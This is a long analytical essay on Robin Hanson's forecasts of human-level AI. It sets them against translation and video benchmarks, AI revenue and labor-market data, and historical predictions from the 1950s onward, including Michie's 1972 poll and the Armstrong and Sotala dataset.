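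Computing power is one reason to expect the pace to change. In the two decades before 2012, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If 5 percent of progress required that much growth, 372 more years at the same pace would require about 18.6 more thousandfold increases, or a factor of 10⁵⁶. Critics of Hanson's estimate object that this is vastly more computation than evolution could have used to produce human brains. They conclude that researchers' estimates of how far the field has come must rise faster as computing power grows, with much of the visible progress coming near the end.

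This argument is weaker if progress is limited mainly by ideas, since more computing power doesn't help researchers who don't know what to run on it. Computing power also can't grow at that rate forever, and if its growth stalled early, progress might fall below the straight line. Meese and Rossi thought their fields were already slowing. The formula can err in either direction, but a constant pace was an odd assumption for a field whose main tool was improving a thousandfold every twenty years.

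### Translation and video description in 2026

Enough time has passed to check some of the answers. Assuming a constant rate of progress, Cardie's estimate of 20 percent implied human-level language processing in 2093, and Kautz's estimate of 10 percent implied it in 2196.

Machine translation, one of the oldest parts of the field, has moved much faster. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has annotators mark the errors in competing translations, including human ones. According to Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, the human version ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it ranked first for none of the three pairs, and for English to Spanish it came eighth of fifteen.

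The organizers made the 2025 test harder by choosing difficult texts and giving systems whole documents. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that human translations ranked in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. The systems still had trouble with nonstandard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender.

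A model can beat these translations without beating the best translators. Kim and colleagues found at least one marked error in 19 to 87 percent of the human segments, depending on the language pair. Models also still make mistakes that a fluent speaker would not. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that most leading models struggle with. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine Czech word for "nurses", although the record holders must be men. Since the contributors looked for failures, the collection shows what kinds of error remain but not how common they are.

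For the texts and languages that WMT tests, machines caught up with hired translators about eleven years after Cardie's answer, instead of eighty. Doubling every five years from 20 percent would have taken about twelve years to reach 100 percent. The match is partly luck, since the five-year doubling time was only an illustration and translation is only one part of her field.

Hanson's 2012 post also mentions the demonstration that impressed him most at the conference, a program that wrote sentences about short video clips. *Video In Sentences Out* (Barbu, Bridge and colleagues, 2014) describes how the program tracked 25 kinds of object, matched their movements to one of 48 verbs and filled in a template from a vocabulary of 118 words. A typical sentence was "The upright person hit the big ball." The program wrote three sentences for each of 749 clips. Human judges found 26.7 percent of the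 sentences true, and only 7.9 percent described something important in the clip. Hanson called the demonstration "actually pretty impressive, once you understand just how hard the problem is."

In August 2026, annotators checked one-paragraph descriptions of 196 clips by six current models. Most clips lasted around ten seconds, and the descriptions were typically 64 to 95 words long. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators accepted between 54 and 73 percent of the descriptions exactly as written, depending on the model. The percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 2012, since the clips and the judging differ. But the newer standard is far stricter, because a single material error was enough for rejection.

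Some errors are still basic. Given a video of one person cleaning a wall with both hands, Gemini 3.1 Pro described two people twisting a cloth together. Even when annotators accepted a model's paragraph, they rejected some part of that model's separate scene-by-scene account about 35 percent of the time.

Khedia and colleagues did not have people write descriptions for comparison, so it is hard to say how close this is to human level. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, found that current models describe people and settings well but struggle with motion and camera movement. Untrained people struggle with camera work too, for example by confusing a zoom with a camera moving forward, and they leave out important details. A person can take more than ten minutes to write a detailed description of a five-second clip. A model might therefore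 match a casual viewer years before it matches a filmmaker, and Hanson did not specify in his question which of them counted.

Neither case is much evidence about robotic grasping or computer-assisted training, where the researchers put progress below 1 percent. But Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both the translation and the video tests, whereas the 2012 video program could only describe clips with its 118 words. This is a problem for Hanson's whole method, because he treated each field as moving at its own pace, and his rule of defining fields as they stood twenty years earlier made no allowance for a new approach that cuts across them. If one general system can improve at many tasks together, a field's own slow history is a poor guide to when machines will master its problems.

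## Comparing AI booms and measuring what AI earns

In every AI boom, people have said that the latest systems break with the past, and Hanson thinks their record should count against anyone who says so now. In *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a Future of Life Institute interview released on November 24, 2022, he said that excitement about AI or automation returns roughly every thirty years. He listed the 1910s, 1930s, 1960s, 1980s and 2010s, and noted that many people already feared in the 1820s that machines would take all the jobs. In each boom, investors backed new firms, students moved into the field, and the press ran both gushing and worried articles. Then the excitement faded, as it did in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s.

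### A boom every thirty years

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that in each boom people mainly pointed to impressive demonstrations as evidence. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, was one that drew him into the field. In his answer to Return, Hanson wrote that demonstrations like this have appeared in every decade since 1950. He thinks they mislead us because our own minds feel simple, so we underestimate how much a machine still lacks.

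He also doubts that outsiders can settle the matter by listening to both sides, because a few passionate believers will always know more details than many skeptics who have other things to do. He compared this to a debate about 9/11 conspiracy theories, in which the believer sounds better informed. But an outsider can check whether similar groups made similar forecasts before. Hanson suggested that if five of them were wrong, the next has perhaps at most a one in five chance of being right, which could still be enough to deserve attention.

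Laplace's rule gives a similar figure. Hanson's list has five booms before the present one, counting the 1820s, so the chance that this one succeeds is 1/(1 + 5 + 1), or one in seven. If his timetable holds, the next thirty years will include another boom, and the chance that both fail is 6/8, or 75 percent. The history of booms alone therefore only moderately supports his claim that human-level AI will not come within thirty years.

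The number of booms is also uncertain. Three of the five came before electronic computers, so they were booms in automation more than in AI. Hanson's list for AI Impacts instead had booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Counting only the booms of the 1960s and 1980s leaves two failures, and Laplace's rule then gives the present boom a one-in-four chance of success.

In his blog post "This Time Isn't Different", partly reprinted in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*, Hanson argued that most earlier booms also had cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data. He was answering the columnist David Brooks, who thought these had changed the situation. To explain why fast progress in machines has replaced workers so slowly, Hanson suggested that the ability a machine needs to replace a worker may vary between jobs by many orders of magnitude.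 Machines could then improve exponentially and still take over only a few jobs at a time.

Suppose the hardest job needs a machine 10²⁰ times better than the easiest job does, with the other jobs spread evenly over the twenty factors of ten in between. If machines get ten times better every five years, they automate another 5 percent of jobs in that time and all jobs in a century. If the jobs span only four factors of ten, the same rate of progress automates them all in twenty years. Nobody has measured the spread. In his paper on growth with machine intelligence, Hanson had tried a far narrower spread, under which machines went from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years.

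### Large pipes and small pipes

In *This AI boom will also bust* (2016), Hanson compared machine learning to an innovation in pipes. An invention that makes every kind of pipe cheaper might be worth as much as all we now spend on pipes. One that works only for the very largest pipes would produce dramatic demonstrations and media coverage, but would probably be worth much less, because most of the value of pipes is in the many small ones.

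Hanson thought most business uses of data were small. A computer scientist had told him that most firms that think they want advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". Linear regression, one of the oldest and simplest ways to make predictions, fits a straight line to data. Hanson tweeted the remark, and people who had seen such projects from the inside almost all agreed. Deep learning, then in fashion, worked best with plentiful data and needed more skilled staff, so it suited a few very large problems. But managers who didn't understand it were pushing their staff to use it on small ones, where older methods were often better value.

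Hanson then considered what a real revolution would look like. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at risk of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson reasoned that if they were right, the industry that makes predictions from data would soon take in a substantial share of the world's income, and its projects would succeed at an "awe-inspiring rate". But he was hearing that most attempts to use the new methods produced less value than the old methods would have.

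He thought self-driving cars were a plausible exception. But he argued that even if they replaced most drivers within a few decades, automation would still be within its historical range. It would clearly exceed that range only if ten more occupations of that size disappeared in the same period. He concluded that the new methods could not remake the world economy in two decades and that, so far as the boom depended on such hopes, it "must soon bust."

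Readers discussed Hanson's essay *This AI boom will also bust* on LessWrong. One who had worked on neural networks that summer agreed with him, saying that nearly all of the work had gone into getting good training data, and that with good data an older method would have done just as well and run faster. Another asked whether the boom would bust or whether more general systems that needed less data and supervision would take its place.

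The second reader's guess was closer. Once a company has spent an enormous sum training a language model, even a small business can use it without collecting data or hiring specialists. According to EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025), people and firms have adopted chatbots much faster than they adopted earlier computing innovations. Hanson was probably right about how companies were using deep learning in 2016, but he did not allow for a more general version of it. In the 2022 interview, published six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he still placed the world toward the end of the 2010s boom.

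### Testing for a change in automation

Hanson and Keller Scholl looked for signs of a revolution in the US labor market in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020). Hanson told the Future of Life Institute that they examined about 900 kinds of job from 1999 to 2019, using a measure of how automated each job was in each year, and tested which features of a job predicted its level of automation.

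Scholl and Hanson found that the same job features predicted automation throughout the twenty years, and that automation had not sped up. A new kind of automation should have changed which features predicted it, because it would have reached different jobs. For example, machines that could read and write well would start to automate office jobs that earlier machines could not. When a job became more or less automated, its wages and number of workers did not tend to rise or fall as a result.

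These findings are good evidence that an automation revolution had not begun in the years after Frey and Osborne's estimate. They are weak evidence about the present boom, because the data end in 2019, before language models came into wide use. The lack of an effect on employment is also hard to interpret. Automation can mean fewer workers are needed for each sale while lowering prices enough to increase sales, and the two effects may cancel out. Repeating the study with data from the 2020s would show whether the features that predict automation have begun to change.

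### The income share and the year 2150

Hanson prefers to measure AI's progress by the share of the world's income that people pay for it. In his answer to Return, he said the world economy pays by far the most for people, followed by machines in general and then computers, with AI a distant last. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly, which he gave as the reason for his median date of 2150. He said people should worry about AI displacing them once that share is high.

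The copy of this answer on Blaze Media's website has a 2026 copyright notice, but its newest examples of AI are GPT-3 and DALL-E, so Hanson probably wrote it in 2022 or early 2023. His thirty years without human-level AI would then end in the early 2050s. In 2023 he still expected the switch to much faster growth "in the next few centuries", in a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes before arguing against him.

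The gauge has advantages over demonstrations. Customers stop paying for a product that looks impressive but doesn't help them, and workers could use a rising share to judge when to insure themselves against losing their wages. Hanson suggested to the Future of Life Institute watching for the point when computers and software earn as much as human workers do.

But Hanson never showed a calculation that reached 2150 from income figures alone. When the interviewer asked where past trends would lead, he cited his question to researchers about twenty years of progress, which he said had given him estimates of several centuries. He added that brain emulation, the collapse of civilization or a sudden break in the trend could intervene. The chance of emulations or a sudden break may explain why his median is earlier than several centuries. The date therefore seems to depend mostly on the researchers'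 estimates of progress, which are much less reliable than revenue figures.

### Revenue in 2025 and 2026

Hanson told the Future of Life Institute that he had bet the economist Alex Tabarrok, his colleague at George Mason, that products like GPT-3 would bring in less than $1 billion over roughly the next ten years. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave about even odds at the time. Hanson argued that a technology that might not earn even $1 billion could not be about to transform the world economy. He called paying customers the most straightforward sign that such a change was coming.

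That sign appeared quickly. A prediction market called *Will OpenAI have $1 billion in revenue in 2025?* resolved yes in August 2025, after Reuters reported that the company's revenue was running at $12 billion a year. ChatGPT is the kind of product Hanson had in mind, so on the terms he described, he lost the bet within three years of the interview.

Revenue has since grown even faster. In 2023, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $100 million a year. By May 2026, the company had announced a rate of $30 billion, 300 times as much. Some people who expected rapid progress in AI also underestimated revenue. A forecaster at Planned Obsolescence made predictions for 2025 in December 2024 that were somewhat too optimistic about test scores but "much too bearish about AI revenue".

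The level of AI income is still low, as Hanson would expect. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that the US AI sector earned perhaps $100 billion from AI services in 2025. That is about a third of 1 percent of US output, which was roughly $30 trillion. If two-thirds of income goes to wages, as Hanson assumed in his 2008 essay, workers earned $20 trillion, or 200 times as much as AI. The time until AI earns as much as workers do is

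years = ln(200) / ln(1 + *g*)

where *g* is how much faster AI's income grows than wages each year.

| Yearly growth of AI income relative to wages | Years until the two are equal | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 126 | About 2150 |
| 10% | 56 | About 2081 |
| 30% | 20 | About 2045 |
| 100% | 8 | About 2033 |
| 200% | 5 | About 2030 |

AI's income would equal wages in 2150 if it outgrew them by only 4.3 percent a year. Recent growth has been many times faster, so extrapolating Hanson's gauge from the last few years now gives a much earlier date. But such growth cannot continue for long. If Anthropic's revenue rose another 300-fold in three years, it would reach $9 trillion, and if it did so again, it would be about 24 times the size of the present world economy. The date also depends on when growth slows. If AI's income doubles relative to wages every year for three more years and then outgrows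 them by 4.3 percent a year, the two will be equal in about 2105.

AI systems may also do a lot of work even if their share of income is low. Income is price times quantity, so if they do ten times as much work at a tenth of the price, their income stays the same. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, quotes an estimate that US output of AI, adjusted for quality, grew by about 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025, or roughly 24-fold each year. The estimate combines the growth of computing capacity with the falling price of reaching a given test score. It surely overstates the gain to customers, since 24 times as many queries are rarely worth 24 times as much. But it shows how far revenue can diverge from the amount of work machines do.

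This is a serious weakness if the economy works as Jones describes, with most spending going to the few jobs that machines can't do. Machines could then take over nearly every task and still earn a small share of income, because competition would make their work cheap. The gauge would stay low until the last human tasks disappeared. It could also overstate what the machines themselves earn, since some of the revenue of AI companies pays for their human staff.

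The Remote Labor Index measures ability more directly. Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. When they introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent each for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

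A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months does not resemble the slow, steady displacement Hanson described. It also means that a model can do a large part of one kind of paid work before AI earns even 1 percent of national income. If that gap is typical, AI's share of income will lag well behind its ability. The result doesn't mean that AI can do 41 percent of jobs, because a freelance project comes with a clear brief and a finished product to deliver, while most jobs also involve dealing with colleagues and deciding what needs doing.

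The national economy gives Hanson more support. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US output by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money goes to imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6 percent. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Larger figures often come from subtracting data center construction from growth and treating the rest as what would have happened without AI. The commentator Matthew Yglesias rejects that method because, without the boom, some of the same workers and money would have gone into other projects.

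EconoFact cites studies by the MIT Media Lab and McKinsey which found in 2025 that most businesses were not yet getting meaningful returns from AI, which is close to what Hanson was hearing from companies in 2016. But slow economic effects don't have to mean slow progress in AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, yet consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They expect AI to affect output with "long and variable lags", and suggest growth of 4 or 5 percent as a more reasonable forecast. On their view, Hanson could be right about the economy of the 2030s even if his forecast for the technology is off by a century.

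### If the boom ends in a crash

Hanson told the Future of Life Institute that if investors thought this boom was different, he would expect rising prices for suitable computers and for the companies likely to own the software, and rising wages for people with the right skills. If the effects were going to reach the whole economy, the signs should appear across the technology sector, not only in a small part of it such as deep learning. In November 2022 he thought technology shares had moved less over the previous decade than in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and he doubted that AI was the main reason for Google's or Apple's share price.

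Three years later, most of those signs were visible. EconoFact reported in December 2025 that the ratio of US share prices to companies' average earnings over the previous ten years was close to its dot-com peak. Shares in the seven largest technology companies had risen far more than the rest of the market, and the best AI researchers were getting extraordinary pay. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), which predicts a crash, investors had bet a trillion dollars on generative AI and there had never been an AI bubble like it.

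By Hanson's test, this boom no longer looks like earlier AI booms, but it does look like the dot-com boom, which ended in a crash. High prices are also weaker evidence than they seem, because investors may pay them without thinking human-level AI is likely. Hanson noted that even a 5 percent chance of Google becoming the pivotal company within twenty years could substantially raise its price.

The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on November 5, 2026, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the November 5 fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction, none of which is a sign that AI systems have stopped improving.

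Even a much deeper fall would be weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. American railroad companies borrowed heavily to build lines in the 19th century, and many went bankrupt around the panic of 1873, but railroads still transformed the country. The internet also survived the dot-com crash. EconoFact also describes a case in which a technology works well but its makers cannot earn enough to repay their investors. If several companies sell nearly identical AI systems, competition could push prices down until most of the benefit goes to customers. AI shares would then collapse even as AI spread faster.

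One writer in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* still considers a crash fairly likely but thinks most customers could keep paying for their subscriptions. Morningstar estimates that AI companies' revenue easily covers the cost of running their models, though not the cost of research and training new ones. A shortage of investment would therefore threaten new models more than existing ones. It could delay human-level AI if progress depends on ever larger training runs, and the delay would be longer if getting there required decades of such spending rather than one or two more generations of models.

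EconoFact also mentions a possibility that fits Hanson's view better. Canals were useful, but railroads soon made many of them redundant, and another approach might do the same to language models. Investors in today's companies would lose their money, and human-level AI might then come from brain emulation, as Hanson expected, or from an untried method. A crash alone would not show whether this was happening. Falling revenue as customers gave up on the products, or several years without progress on measures such as the Remote Labor Index, would be much better evidence that this boom was ending like the others.

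## Predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to 2015

Hanson treats past AI booms as evidence against the present one, but how much they count depends on what people expected at the time. A bust is evidence of a failed forecast of human-level AI only if researchers had promised machines as capable as people, rather than useful business software. The early texts contain fewer promises of human-level AI than the field's reputation suggests, and the most famous ones date from before 1971.

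### Forecasts with deadlines, 1950 to 1970

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a test in which an interrogator questions a person and a computer without seeing them and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would be right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes of questioning. He thought the computer would need about 10⁹ bits of storage, roughly 6,000 times as much as the Manchester computer had. He also believed that by 2000 people would talk of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Language models were passing tests of this kind by the mid-2020s, about twenty-five years later than he predicted and with far more storage. Passing the test is also much easier than reaching human-level AI, because a program can keep up a short conversation without being able to do most jobs.

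Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, set much nearer deadlines in a speech that Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in November 1957 (Simon 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their four predictions for the next ten years. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and that one would write music that critics found beautiful. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

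Three of these predictions extended something that programs could already do crudely. Simon told his audience that several computers could play rudimentary chess, that his own group's program could prove theorems, and that a machine at the University of Illinois was composing counterpoint. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy", because success with a simple system may not lead to an intelligent one. The next step often runs into a combinatorial explosion. If a player has 30 possible moves each turn, the number of sequences to check grows from 900 when looking two turns ahead to about 590 trillion when looking ten turns ahead.

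Some readers objected at once, including the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958) mockingly advised forecasters, "Never make negative predictions." In their answer, *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell took his complaint to be that their forecasts were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after their deadline. In an email exchange the next year, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again.

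None of the four was a forecast of human-level AI. To find out what early researchers expected, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of many predictions in a review for Open Philanthropy. The statistician I. J. Good changed his date repeatedly. In 1959, he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962, he predicted that machines would begin designing better machines in 1978. By 1970, he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

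In a 1960 essay that he reprinted in 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earthmoving equipment and serving customers face to face. This is a weak reason for doubt, because people can have a comparative advantage even if machines do every job better. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at design and twice as productive at digging, it makes sense to have machines design and people dig. Taken literally, Simon's sentence was a forecast that machines could do any human work by 1980, though he did not say how cheaply.

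Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. This quotation is better known, but Minsky probably didn't say it. He denied it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, the robot at the center of the article, said that Darrach had invented many quotations or taken them out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

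Minsky later recalled that he had expected an intelligent system to take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of such a range is a 1977 remark by another AI pioneer, John McCarthy, which does not establish what Minsky thought in 1970. Minsky's own statements from 1967 are a better guide, and they were optimistic.

| Year | Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
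|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Mid-2020s |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Decades late |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Critics admire a computer's music | 1967 | Too vague to date |
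| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Most psychological theories are programs or about programs | 1967 | Never |
| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work people can | 1980 | Not by 2026 |
| 1967 | Minsky | Few areas of intellect beyond machines | One generation, so the 1990s | Missed |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to *Life* | Average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Missed, and he denied saying it |
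| 1970 | Good | A machine far more intelligent than any person | 1984–2004 | Missed |

### Early doubts and the word "never"

Other scientists were cautious from the start. In a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to make John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, more hopeful about AI. Minsky bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

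Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from programs that search for solutions by rules of thumb. But he didn't expect anything spectacular that soon from imitating the brain's neurons. Simulated networks then had a few thousand neurons, compared with an estimated ten billion in the brain, and nobody knew how to connect them. He also thought that first-rate translation would require computers to have some notion of meaning. In 1963, he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

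Muehlhauser guesses that, if he had been alive then, he might have believed the optimists after fewer than fifteen hours of study. After more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. The episode counts against the idea that the outside view always works best, because AI had almost no track record in 1961 and Shannon did well by reasoning about what its methods could not yet do.

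The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did this at greater length in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that people use a sense of context that programmers could not capture in explicit rules. Histories of AI differ on whether he was perceptive or badly informed. After reading the 1965 report, Muehlhauser concluded that Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant one programmed with the methods of the day. His criticism of those methods has held up better than his statements about digital computers in general, because language models run on digital computers and, by learning from examples, handle context much better than the programs of the 1960s did.

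Some skeptics predicted what machines would never do. Turing listed claims that a machine could never have a sense of humor, learn from experience, use words properly, make mistakes, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition and that computers cannot have it.

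The claim that machines could not learn from experience was among the first to fail. Michie (1973) recounts in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play at the level of a good county player, far better than Samuel himself. Machine translation has since caught up with hired human translators on many texts, and language models make plenty of mistakes, which machines supposedly could not do. Some of the other claims cannot be tested. In 1949, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, a condition that no sonnet could prove a machine had met.

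Turing's explanation for such claims was that people had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else, and concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. In Kahneman's terms, the skeptics were taking an outside view, with every machine built so far as their reference class. They went wrong because none of those machines had as much storage as Turing expected later ones to have.

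### Michie's poll of 1972

Famous quotations are weak evidence of what most researchers thought, because people with exciting forecasts have more reason to publish them. A better source is the poll that Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, reported in *Nature*. In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when a computer would show intelligence "at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected it within twenty years, 32 percent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 percent later.

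The typical answer was therefore about fifty years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* treats twenty and fifty years as the respondents' estimates, which makes the median fifty. If the estimates in the middle group were instead spread evenly between twenty and fifty years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Either way, the dates predicted by nearly three-fifths of the respondents have now passed, and the rest could still be right.

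Katja Grace (2015) uses the poll in *Michie and overoptimism* to question the belief that early researchers always expected human-level AI in twenty years. The collection of published predictions that people usually cite has only eleven others from before 1980, so the poll covers about six times as many people. Its median prediction was also further in the future than those of almost all later surveys, which were typically thirty to forty years away.

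However, the poll came sixteen years after AI research began, when Simon and Newell's deadlines had already passed. It shows that most researchers were cautious by 1972, but it does not show what they thought in 1957. Michie did not explain how the respondents were chosen. He warned that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and that he could offer only samples of opinion.

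In June 1972, Michie and nine others met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss dangers from machine intelligence, and they said it was too early to speculate about its effects on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, argues that their caution was disingenuous and partly a response to threats to their funding.

### Two downturns in funding

In 1966, a US advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. The government then canceled its funding for translation projects. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits, and funding for neural network research almost disappeared afterward. Around 1973, the US defense research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical review of the field in 1973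 and proposed giving up research on robots. The British government then ended its support for AI at all but two universities.

Disappointed hopes explain a large part of the cuts in AI funding, but these were mostly the hopes of funders who wanted working products. The translation committee, for example, judged machine translations, which could disappoint people who had never expected human-level AI. Some of the American cuts came instead from the Mansfield Amendment, a law that made DARPA favor research with military uses. Historians disagree about whether the whole field shrank. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson describes 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of practical applications kept overall funding up.

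The next boom relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One at the Digital Equipment Corporation helped put together customers' computer orders and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. DuPont had 100 such systems in use and 500 more in development. In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's review. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

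Researchers who remembered the 1960s were uneasy. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott warned of an "AI winter" if expectations rose too high, and urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public. An AI winter came later in the decade, when the market for expert systems and the special computers that ran them collapsed. The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s without producing the intelligent computers it had promised.

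Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems. The predictions collected for later studies include only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. Both men extrapolated the growth of computing power. If Muehlhauser is right, the second bust was a failure of products and business plans and should not count as a failed forecast of human-level AI. The boom of the 1950s and 1960s would then be the only failure, and Laplace's rule would give the present boom a one-in-three chance of success.

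### Ninety-five dated predictions

The most cited statistical study is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Two researchers for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster considered 50 percent likely, or the median answer in a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, though he says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stands by it.

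The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but 34 of the 95 fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical answers, and that both resembled fifteen earlier predictions that had already failed. They were not surprised that experts did badly, because experts do best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and nobody had ever received feedback on a forecast of human-level AI.

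The comparison with failed predictions is weak evidence, because only fairly short forecasts could have failed by 2012. A prediction made in 1990, for example, could have failed by then only if it named a date within 22 years.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They seem to have used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong redid the count with people sorted by occupation. Here, "AGI researchers" means people working directly on general intelligence.

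| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The familiar forecast of about twenty years was most common among people who had chosen to work on general intelligence or to write about the future, though the groups are small and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". These people may have known more about the subject, or chosen it because they were already optimistic.

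AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few other predictions, leaving 65. Half of the forecasters who gave a year by which AI would be more likely than not chose one before 2037. Predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future, except for six very early ones, which were all shorter than the median wait of thirty years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, the probability that all six would be is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 percent. The founders of the field seem to have been unusually optimistic.

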